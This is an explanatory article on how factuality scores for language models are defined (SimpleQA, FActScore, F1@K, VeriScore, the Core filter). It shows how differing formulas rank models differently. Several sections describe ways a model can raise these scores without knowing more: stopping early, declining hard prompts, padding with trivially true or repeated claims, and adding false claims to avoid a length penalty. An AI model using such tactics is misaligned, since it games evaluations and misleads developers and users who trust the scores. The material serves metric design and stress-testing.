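# Precision, recall and abstention in factuality scores for language models

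## What a factuality score counts

Large language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which is called hallucination. A factuality score summarizes a model's performance on a set of prompts whose replies can be checked, based on how much it got right, how much it got wrong, and how often it declined to answer. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Two evaluators can rank models in opposite orders from the same replies because they use different denominators.

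Factuality evaluations use two formats. In short question answering, the model gets a question with one right answer, and the grader gives the whole reply a single grade. In long-form evaluation, the model writes a paragraph or a page, which the grader must split into separate claims before grading.

### Short answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presented SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, each meant to have one indisputable answer. A language model grades each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "I don't know" is an abstention, graded as not attempted, and so is a reply that tells the user to search the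 internet, because it neither gives the reference answer nor contradicts it. The team checked 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two.

Some benchmarks add a fourth grade. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and a model that replies "25" is graded "partially correct". Every scoring formula then has to specify how to count partially correct answers.

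### Long answers

A single grade does not work for a biography, because even one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed the two kinds. It therefore splits the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and scores each one. A plainer word for an atomic fact is "claim". Most later work on long answers also splits the text into claims and checks each one.

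*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the automated version works. A program splits the answer into sentences and gives each one to a language model, along with examples of sentences that people have already split into claims. One sentence from a generated biography of Ylona Garcia, for example, lists three television shows she has appeared in and gives the full name of one, *ASAP*. It yields eight claims: that she has appeared in various TV shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, what *ASAP* stands for, that *ASAP* is a TV show, and, for each of the other two programmes, that she appeared in it and that it is a TV show. For each claim, the program retrieves the five best-matching Wikipedia passages and gives them to a second model with the claim and the question "True or False?" For this sentence, Min and colleagues had human annotators check the claims. The annotators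 found support for the first four claims and none for the two other appearances. They marked the remaining two claims, that those programmes are TV shows, as irrelevant because they matter only if she appeared in the programmes. Four supported claims out of eight gives a score of 0.5, whereas an all-or-nothing grade for the sentence would have been zero.

A claim is "supported" if a chosen source backs it, which is deliberately a weaker standard than truth. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported ChatGPT claims about little-known people against the wider web and found support for three, so a different source would have produced a slightly different score.

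The score also depends on how large each claim is, which is a choice. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example of a two-sentence text saying that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore, an earlier system that keeps qualifying details attached, extracts two claims. RefChecker, which breaks text into subject-relation-object triples, extracts four. If only the year is wrong, the text scores 1 out of 2 with VeriScore's claims and 3 out of 4 with RefChecker's. But small claims can omit details a checker needs, as "France has a population of 64.5 million" omits the date. TriQua attaches the date and the exclusion to the main statement as qualifiers but counts each as a separate unit, so the text still scores 3 out of 4.

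### The FActScore definition

Min and colleagues' formula is the starting point for claim-level scoring. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ a prompt from the set $X$, $y = M_x$ the model's reply, $A_y$ the list of claims in that reply, and $S$ the source. Then

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } S]$$

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,]$$

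The first line is the share of a reply's claims that the source supports, and the second averages that share over replies. Every claim within a reply has the same weight, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong supporting role in an obscure film. Every reply also has the same weight, however many claims it makes. If one reply makes 2 claims, both supported, and another makes 40, with 20 supported, the score is 0.75, although only 22 of the 42 claims are supported.

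Because of the condition after the bar, "$M_x$ responds", the average leaves out prompts on which the model abstains. ChatGPT abstained on 14.2% of the biographies, and its published score of 58.3% is the average over the 85.8% it did answer. Counting the abstentions as zeros would have given 50.0%. A model that wrote one flawless biography and declined all the others would score 100%. Min and colleagues wrote that the score measures precision and that they left recall to future work.

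### Precision and recall of claims

Both words come from information retrieval, and for long answers they carry over directly:

- Factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims the answer makes
- Factual recall = facts the answer contains, out of those it should contain ÷ all facts it should contain

FActScore is the average factual precision of the replies a model gives. Measuring recall also requires a list of what belongs in the answer. Min and colleagues use a generated biography of Mary I of England to show why one might want to measure recall. The biography is precise throughout but never mentions how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

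*Beyond Precision* (2026) has a language model judge whether the answer covers each fact on a reference list, and then combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score. If an answer makes 20 claims of which 16 are supported, and covers 10 of the 25 facts on the list, its precision is 0.80, its recall 0.40 and its F1 0.53. The recall score depends on someone's decision about which facts belong on the list. Liu and colleagues decline to measure recall because they consider that a reference list, or a target number of facts, brings in more subjectivity. That is a fair objection to any particular list, but a precise answer that leaves out central facts is still not a good one.

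### The short-answer formulas on two models

Short answers don't need to be split into separate claims, and all the usual scores are calculated from three counts: $C$ correct, $W$ wrong, and $D$ declined. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong and declines 10. Model B gets 40 right and 10 wrong and declines 50.

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better |
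|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (C + W) / (C + W + D) | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Accuracy | C / (C + W + D) | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Accuracy when attempted | C / (C + W) | 0.56 | 0.80 | B |
| Error share | W / (C + W + D) | 0.40 | 0.10 | B |
| Hallucination rate | W / (W + D) | 0.80 | 0.17 | B |
| Net score | (C − W) / (C + W + D) | 0.10 | 0.30 | B |

Accuracy when attempted roughly corresponds to precision, and accuracy to recall, if each question counts as one fact the model should supply. Wei and colleagues draw the same parallel and warn that it is not exact.

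Accuracy is coverage times accuracy when attempted (for B, 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40), and net score is accuracy minus error share. The three counts add up to the number of questions, so it takes two of them to describe what a model did. A published score is only one number, so whoever computes it has to decide, explicitly or by default, how many abstentions are as bad as one error.

Hallucination rate is the easiest row to misread, because its denominator is only the replies that were not correct. A has a rate of 0.80, although only 40 of its 90 answers are false. The rate can also rise while a model improves. If A learned the answers to 5 of the 10 questions it used to decline, it would have 55 right, 40 wrong and 5 declined, and its hallucination rate would rise to 0.89 with the same number of errors. A leading model can also have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads Artificial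 Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference means that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Those errors make up more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%.

When a benchmark has partially correct answers, Jackson and colleagues count them in the denominator of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score, but never in the numerator. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the correct value is 24.8, therefore has the same effect on the net score as "I don't know".

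A score's name does not reliably identify its formula. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a reply as accurate if it is a correct answer or a correct abstention, and counts any answer to a question the model should have declined as a hallucination. One of its tests has 100 questions, all of which call for abstention. A model that declines everything gets 100% accuracy on that test, but would get zero under the formula in the table. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports a "hedging rate", which is the share of questions not attempted, or one minus coverage. Net score was called the Omniscience Index until recently, and its scale also varies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the net score of Mythos 5.1 as 0.57, which Artificial Analysis would print as 57.

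### Why A and B can both be the better model

A gives ten more right answers than B and thirty more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how the answers will be used. An engineer who wants leads and will test every one loses a few minutes to a bad lead and may gain a lot from a good one, so B is less useful because it leaves half the questions unanswered. For a clerk who copies answers into patient records without checking them, 40 false entries among 90 would be a disaster. The clerk would rather use B and look up the 50 missing answers elsewhere. A is the better model only if one extra right answer does more good than three extra wrong answers do harm.

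Each formula fixes in advance how errors are weighed against abstentions. Accuracy gives zero for both, so a guess can only help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under any grading that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Accuracy when attempted does not penalize abstentions, which, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes, encourages models to decline to answer. Net score lets one error cancel one right answer, which is only one of many possible penalties.

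The scores clearly differ for a model that declines all 100 questions. It has the worst possible accuracy, 0, and the best possible hallucination rate, also 0. Its accuracy when attempted is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Its net score is 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, most of which gave more wrong answers than right ones. They add that no real model came close to declining every question; the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of them.

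Real models differ in the same way as A and B, but less starkly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its accuracy and error share are both higher, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference in net score is within the error bars.

An evaluator can also combine scores, but must then decide how much weight to give each one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* builds its overall index of model ability from several benchmarks. AA-Omniscience contributes 15% of the total, 10% through accuracy and 5% through one minus the hallucination rate. With that two-to-one weighting, A would score 0.40 and B 0.54. A would overtake B only if accuracy had more than about 86% of the weight.

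## How precision scores rise when a model says less or says the obvious

A model can only answer or decline a short question, but in a long answer it also determines how many claims to make and which ones. Factual precision depends heavily on both. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that precision is still the usual measure for long answers. A model can raise its precision without any gain in knowledge, either by stopping before the claims it has low confidence in or by adding claims that are almost certain to be true.

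### Stopping early

Suppose a model has six claims to make about a person, and the probabilities that the source supports them are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The model states the most probable claims first.

| Claims stated | Expected precision | Expected supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 3.63 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 4.23 |
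| 6 | 0.77 | 4.63 |

Write the probabilities as $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots$ If the answer stops after $n$ claims, its expected precision is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

This average never rises as $n$ grows, because each new claim is at most as likely to be right as the ones before it. The fourth claim in the example is right four times out of five, and most readers would want it, yet it lowers precision from 0.94 to 0.91. A claim raises the score only if it is more reliable than the average of the claims already in the answer, so an answer containing only the first claim has the highest expected score.

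A model can also raise its FActScore by declining prompts it would answer poorly, because the metric leaves abstentions out of its average. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for those who appear least often. If ChatGPT had written only about the most famous people, its score would have risen from 58% toward 80%.

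Models tend to put their more reliable claims first. In all three systems that Min and colleagues tested, precision was clearly lower late in a biography than at the start. They suggested that the facts that come early, such as nationality and profession, are repeated more often in training text, and that an early mistake may lead to later ones. If the decline comes from early mistakes, a model could write long answers without losing precision by getting the opening right.

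Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested these explanations on GPT-4o. They asked for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words and checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if that failed, against Google results. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. To see whether errors spread, they falsified facts in the first sentence and had the model continue. Precision fell from 97.1% to 83.0% in the first sentence but only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second, and the text after the first sentence was, if anything, slightly more precise overall.

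The amount of preceding text made no real difference either. A 200-word account of someone's career was about 92% precise whether it followed 100 words about their early life or 400. But precision fell when the model had to write more on one subject. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on their career, 86.0% of the claims had support, compared with 88.3% when it wrote two answers with 200 words on each subject. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, which is also the assumption behind the six-claim example.

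The four-point drop in precision between 100 and 500 words is enough to rank the short biography above the long one. Yet if the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the long biography contains nearly five times as many supported claims, and about 89.5% of the claims in its extra 400 words are supported.

### Precision against the number of supported claims

ChatGPT's score of 58.3% comes from a 2023 human evaluation, whose ranking is now out of date. Min and colleagues gave the same 183 names to InstructGPT, which scored 42.5%, and to PerplexityAI, which could search the web and scored 71.5%. InstructGPT answered 99.5% of the prompts, PerplexityAI 90.7% and ChatGPT 85.8%. Min and colleagues presumed that abstaining had helped ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Counting abstentions as zeros halves the gap between InstructGPT and ChatGPT but does not change the order of the three systems.

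The number of supported claims a user gets per prompt is the share of prompts answered times the claims per answer times the precision. For these three systems it is about 11, 17 and 26, again in the same order. The order changes in a larger comparison, in which an automated version of FActScore graded twelve models on biographies of 500 other people. Min and colleagues released the first three columns below. The last two are calculated from them, and are approximate because the precision column averages over answers, not claims.

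| Model | Prompts answered (%) | Claims per answer | Precision (%) | Supported claims per prompt | Unsupported claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2 | 60.8 | 73.1 | 39.2 | 14.4 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 37.0 | 71.6 | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| Alpaca 65B | 100.0 | 17.1 | 55.6 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| InstructGPT | 99.8 | 27.7 | 52.8 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 100.0 | 16.6 | 47.7 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
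| Alpaca 7B | 100.0 | 17.4 | 39.7 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 16.1 | 25.4 |
| MPT Chat 7B | 88.8 | 37.3 | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| Oasst-pythia 12B | 100.0 | 39.7 | 25.1 | 10.0 | 29.7 |
| Dolly 12B | 100.0 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 5.3 | 19.3 |
| StableLM-tuned 7B | 66.6 | 38.0 | 17.3 | 4.4 | 20.9 |

Alpaca 65B ranks third on precision and eighth on supported claims. Vicuna 13B has precision nine points lower than Alpaca's and declines almost a quarter of the prompts, but it gives 18.2 supported claims per prompt, compared with Alpaca's 9.5. GPT-4 and ChatGPT have nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 gives three-quarters more supported claims. The penalty for very short answers in Min and colleagues' software would hardly affect these comparisons, because it applies only to answers with fewer than ten claims.

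Vicuna makes 8.7 more supported claims than Alpaca, but also 13.2 more unsupported ones, so the choice between them depends on the use, as it did for models A and B. Ranking by supported claims alone would be no improvement, because Oasst-pythia would beat Alpaca 65B despite making about thirty unsupported claims per biography. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims next to the score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports the number of supported claims alongside precision and also checks helpfulness, to catch answers that are correct but irrelevant.

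### Answers with almost no claims

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be more factual. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, answered requests for a biography with a few words at most. Its replies contained an average of 0.6 claims, 0.4 of them supported, while the original model's contained 27.6, with 12.0 supported. Yet the FAITH model had the highest precision of all, 0.374 against 0.351 for the original. When irrelevant claims were discarded, its lead grew to 0.372 against 0.283 and became statistically significant. It ranked last on F1@K, which also depends on reaching a certain number of supported claims.

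Some replies this short make no claims, so their precision is zero divided by zero, and the evaluator has to choose a value. Amatya and colleagues chose zero. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, the FAITH model averaged 0.1 claims per reply and scored 0.101 under this rule. Leaving out the replies without claims raises its score to 0.781. The untrained model, which gave about 20 supported claims per reply, scored 0.618 with replies without claims counted as zero. The choice of rule can therefore move a nearly silent model from far below an informative one to apparently well above it, and a reader of the published score might never learn which rule was used.

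Accuracy when attempted has the same weakness on short questions. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL, another of the five methods, by running its developers' released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Before KnowRL training, the model declined 10.2% of the questions and got 9 right, for a score of 2.00%. After training, it declined 93.0% and got 2 right, for a score of 5.71%.

A long answer can also keep its precision while losing the fact the user asked for. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) took long answers to 6,733 questions and had a language model delete the most important piece of information from each. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the shortened answer describes his resistance to American and Mexican forces but never mentions the Apache. On open-ended questions, the deletions cut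 the number of claims from 29 to 20, but FActScore stayed about the same. Replacing the key fact with a false one lowered the score by only 5 to 7%.

### Saying the obvious

Precision also rises when a model adds claims that are almost certain to be right. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, adding $k$ more supported claims gives a precision of $(S+k)/(T+k)$, which approaches 1 as $k$ grows. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 reaches 0.80 after 30 such additions, even though it still contains the same 10 unsupported claims.

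*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how little the additions need to contain. Jiang and colleagues wrote two kinds of bad biography by hand for five people. The uninformative kind states that the person has a name, has certain abilities and will not live forever. The repetitive kind takes one fact that is probably true, such as that the actress Kalki Koechlin is Indian, and rewords it about twenty times. They gave these as examples to the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, which generated many more. They then tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results and asked both models for biographies of people who were not in the training set. The last column in the table shows the scores after applying Core, the filter they built in response.

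| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than normal Mistral by stating the obvious, such as that a person has a name, which requires no knowledge of the person. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is because a model needs at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

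Padding answers with uninformative text inflates precision most when a model's normal text scores low, so weak models have the most to gain from it. On geographic topics, where Mistral's normal text already scored 79.9%, uninformative text scored 86.7%. On medical questions, with a grader that uses web search, the gain was 0.2 points.

Padding can also offset the effect of false claims on the score. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary answers, made about half of the supported claims false, and then appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. Fewer than ten added sentences were enough for the corrupted answers to score higher than the originals on FActScore.

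### How Core filters claims

Core sits between the program that extracts the claims and the one that checks them.

1. The usual extractor splits the answer into claims.
2. An entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another, compares the claims in pairs. If either claim in a pair entails the other, Core can keep only one of the two. The entailment model also checks that each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since extractors make mistakes.
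3. Core gives each claim a weight for informativeness. For this the evaluator supplies a list $H$ of statements that are true of nearly anyone, such as "X is a person" and "X breathes". A second model estimates how probable the claim $c$ is given each statement $h$ on the list, and the weight is
$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\,\bigl[-\log p(c \mid h)\bigr]$$
A claim with a probability of 0.99 weighs 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 weighs 3.0. Core then subtracts a small constant, so that a claim that follows from the list has a negative weight.
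4. A solver picks the set of claims with the largest total weight. With $x_i = 1$ if claim $i$ stays and $0$ if it goes, it maximizes $\sum_i w_i x_i$ under the condition that $x_i + x_j \le 1$ for every pair in which one claim entails the other. A further condition limits the share of claims that do not follow from their sentences.
5. The grader checks only the claims in that set and calculates their precision.

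An extractor might produce four claims from the sentence "Michael Collins was the command module pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969": the full statement, the same statement without the year, that he was a command module pilot, and that he was a pilot. Each claim entails the next, so Core keeps only one, and its weights favor the full statement because it is the least probable beforehand. The weights also prevent a model from scoring well by listing alternatives. If an answer yields the claims that a coin landed heads, that it landed tails, and that it landed both ways, Core selects the last one, which is false, and the score is zero.

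With Core, both kinds of bad biography score below normal ones. Removing duplicates can't fully explain the drop to 21.9% for repetitive text, because removing the duplicates of a true claim still leaves one true claim. The weights probably favor the rewording that strays furthest from the original fact, which is also the least likely to have support. Core also lowered the score for normal answers to the medical questions, from 83.4% to 71.3%, so scores that use Core should not be compared with scores that don't.

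Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Core may not stop every manipulation and that it is only as good as its entailment and probability models. Swapping the entailment model for two others changed little, with correlations of at least 0.98. They checked that Core's scores moved in the right direction, but did not compare them with human judgments of what the precision should be, which they consider hard to collect. Even with better models, Core would still give full marks to an answer consisting of one specific, true sentence, because it calculates precision.

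### True claims about something else

A claim can be informative but irrelevant to the question. When Amatya and colleagues had a model write about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. That reply scored 0.93, calculated as the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. VeriScore, their main grader for long answers, credits irrelevant claims like these. It also credits near-duplicates, such as two claims that differ only in saying "a" or "an" community leader.

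Every model in the comparison except the FAITH model put true but irrelevant claims into 36 to 46% of its biographies. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the fact-seeking instructions. Those drops are upper limits because the language model that judged relevance was too strict. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of its "irrelevant" labels. Zhao and colleagues left out the relevance check because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in model answers. Both observations may well be correct, since Zhao's team was testing GPT-4o, a much stronger model than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

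Automation made this problem worse. In the 2023 human evaluation, irrelevant claims counted against the system. Annotators judged roughly one in six of PerplexityAI's claims irrelevant, often because the system had copied search results that were not about the person. The automated FActScore checks only whether a claim is true. Reporting the number of claims does not solve the problem. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) points out that a count does not measure how informative the claims are.

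### Phrases with no content

Padding raises FActScore because the added claims are true and the grader correctly marks them as true. Some graders of summaries even give higher scores for text that makes no claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each grader rated highest, and chose the phrase "the document discusses". They then tested it on six graders that score how well a summary agrees with its source.

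Replacing the summary with the fragment raised the average score by more than 0.2 on four of the six metrics (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). Appending it to the summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the factual errors did. The gains were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models and by small ones. In an example Ramprasad and Wallace picked for effect, MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

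Ramprasad and Wallace defend testing these graders on sentence fragments, even if nobody built them for that purpose, because developers present them as suitable for any pair of document and summary. The phrases barely changed the scores from the sixth grader, GPT-4o-mini with a prompt asking it to rate consistency. But when the source contradicted what the model had learned in training, this grader rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

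### Strategies to try on a new score

Anyone who designs a factuality score can look for these weaknesses before using it, by scoring replies that are obviously bad. Researchers already do something similar with programs that check facts. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a checker that labels every item correct, as a floor for its metric. Min and colleagues included a grader that marks every claim as supported, which gives all systems 100% and so cannot rank them. For a score, the equivalent is a set of fixed strategies for answering:

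- Always decline. Every reply is "I don't know", which earns a perfect hallucination rate and leaves FActScore with no replies to average.
- Always answer. The model guesses wherever it would have abstained. If model B did this and one guess in ten succeeded, it would end with 45 right answers and 55 wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise from 0.40 to 0.45, while its net score would fall from 0.30 to −0.10.
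- One safe claim. Every biography is a single sentence that is almost certainly true, such as that the subject is a person. Precision should be close to 100%.
- One claim repeated. The same sentence appears in twenty different wordings. Precision is as high as before, but the answer now seems to contain twenty supported claims, so this strategy also beats scores that guard against brevity by counting claims.

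The replies should go through the whole process, including claim extraction and the rule for replies without claims, since either can change the result. A short script can write most of the replies without a model. Min and colleagues reported in 2023 that their software cost about $1 per 100 sentences. At that price, grading 500 one-sentence biographies costs $5 and grading 500 twenty-sentence ones costs $100. If one of the strategies scores higher than an ordinary model, the designer can change the formula or publish a second number that reveals the strategy. Coverage reveals the first two strategies, and the count of distinct, relevant, supported claims reveals the last two.

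## Counting correct claims up to a target length

When precision and claim count are reported separately, readers have to weigh one against the other, so evaluators who want a single number must include the count in the score. FActScore's software does this by penalizing very short answers. Much of the later work instead uses F1@K, which credits each supported claim up to a target of K.

### FActScore's length penalty

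The code that Min (2023) released multiplies the precision of each answer by a factor that depends on the number of claims $n$:

$$\text{penalty}(n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > \gamma \\ e^{\,1-\gamma/n} & \text{if } n \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

By default, $\gamma$ is 10. An answer with ten claims keeps its full score. The score is multiplied by 0.78 for an answer with eight claims, 0.37 for five, 0.02 for two and 0.0001 for one. Ten claims is about two sentences, and Min and colleagues expect the penalty to change a ranking only if some system consistently writes overly short answers. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 turns the penalty off.

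The penalty stops a model from scoring well with a single safe claim. The score of a biography that contains only the claim that its subject is a person drops from 1.00 to 0.0001. But a model can still avoid the penalty by repeating one claim in twenty wordings, since every claim the extractor returns adds to $n$. It can also avoid the penalty by writing only its ten safest claims.

Unsupported claims also add to $n$. A short answer with $S$ supported claims scores $(S/n)\,e^{1-\gamma/n}$, which for a fixed $S$ rises until $n$ reaches $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 10$, any answer with fewer than ten claims can therefore raise its score by adding a false one. For example, adding five false claims to an answer with five supported claims raises its score from 0.37 to 0.50.

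The code treats a reply with no claims as an abstention and leaves it out of the average, so it is safer than a reply with one claim, which counts as almost zero. A refusal that contains some text may be left out or scored. The software checks for refusals only if the user switches detection on, and its generic detector flags any reply that begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more", so it would count a biography of someone who helped provide more housing as a refusal.

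### The formula for F1@K

Jerry Wei and colleagues (a different Wei from the one behind SimpleQA) proposed F1@K in 2024 as part of SAFE, a system that checks claims with Google searches. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, restate it for an answer with $n$ claims, $S$ of them supported:

$$P = \frac{S}{n} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

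The score is 0 if $S = 0$. $P$ is ordinary factual precision. $R_K$ stands in for factual recall and is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, capped at 1. It is not computed from a list of facts. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.80 and, with $K = 26$, a recall of 0.62 and a score of 0.70, regardless of which 16 facts it gives.

The F1@K average includes prompts the model declines. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as an answer whose claims are all false. FActScore doesn't penalize abstention, but under F1@K a model scores higher by answering than by abstaining, even if only one claim in fifty is correct.

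### VeriScore

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, built a complete evaluation around F1@K, and several later papers use it. It works in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three earlier sentences and one later one as context. It writes out the verifiable claims, each of which describes a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinions and figures of speech such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape".
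2. The system enters each claim into Google and keeps up to ten results.
3. A second model labels the claim supported if the results back every part of it, and unsupported otherwise.
4. The system calculates F1@K for each answer and averages it over the prompts of one kind.

Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of extracted claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. SAFE's lists included items such as "3.2 is a number".

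For each kind of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer across all the models they tested. K was 32 for LongFact (prompts about objects and concepts from many fields), 26 for biographies, 24 for continuations of non-fiction books, 21 for each of two sets of Reddit questions, 11 for prompts from users' conversations with ChatGPT, and 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers. The median includes unsupported claims, but only supported ones count toward the target, so an answer with the median number of claims gets full recall only if all of them are supported. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, instead sets K to the median number of supported claims, which makes the target easier to reach.

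The change from precision to F1@K moved some of the 16 models a long way. These are four of the results on LongFact, with the scores in percent:

| Model | Sentences per answer | Precision | Recall (K = 32) | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.8 | 85.4 | 89.8 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 16.9 | 87.7 | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 22.1 | 64.4 | 78.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 10.2 | 90.8 | 56.3 | 64.7 |

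The November version of GPT-3.5 had the highest precision of all 16 models but ranked thirteenth on F1@K. Song and colleagues attribute this to its short answers. GPT-3.5 ranked below Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, even though more than a third of that model's claims were unsupported.

In these results, "unsupported" rarely means that a search contradicted the claim. When annotators compared 320 claims with their search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Amatya and colleagues checked VeriScore's labels against those of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Wrongly rejecting a claim lowers $S$, which reduces both precision and recall. Claim extraction is also noisy. Two runs on the same answers returned identical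 lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

### Which extra claims raise the score

While $S$ is below K, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n+K}$$

Suppose the model is considering one more claim, which has probability $p$ of being supported. The claim adds 1 to $n$ for certain and $p$ to $S$ on average, so the expected score becomes $2(S+p)/(n+K+1)$. This is higher than before whenever

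$$p > \frac{S}{n+K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}$$

Below the target length, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. An answer scoring 0.6, for example, gains from any claim that is more than 30% likely to be true. Since the score cannot exceed 1, this threshold never rises above 0.5. To maximize its score, a model should therefore state every claim it thinks more likely true than false, and many that it thinks more likely false.

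In the six-claim example from the previous section, expected precision was highest after one claim. With K = 6, expected F1@K rises from 0.28 after one claim to 0.73 after four, 0.769 after five and 0.772 after six. The sixth claim raises the score slightly even though it has only a 40% chance of being correct.

Once an answer passes the target, recall stays at 1, the score becomes $2S/(n+S)$, and only precision can change it. Adding a claim then helps roughly when its probability of being true exceeds the answer's current precision. For an answer with 80% of its claims supported, the probability needed jumps from 0.44 just before the Kth supported claim to about 0.80 just after it.

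The score therefore depends heavily on K. Suppose answer A makes 10 claims, all supported, and answer B makes 60, 48 of them supported.

| K | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | A |
| 12.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | tie |
| 21 | 0.65 | 0.89 | B |
| 32 | 0.48 | 0.89 | B |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.77 | B |

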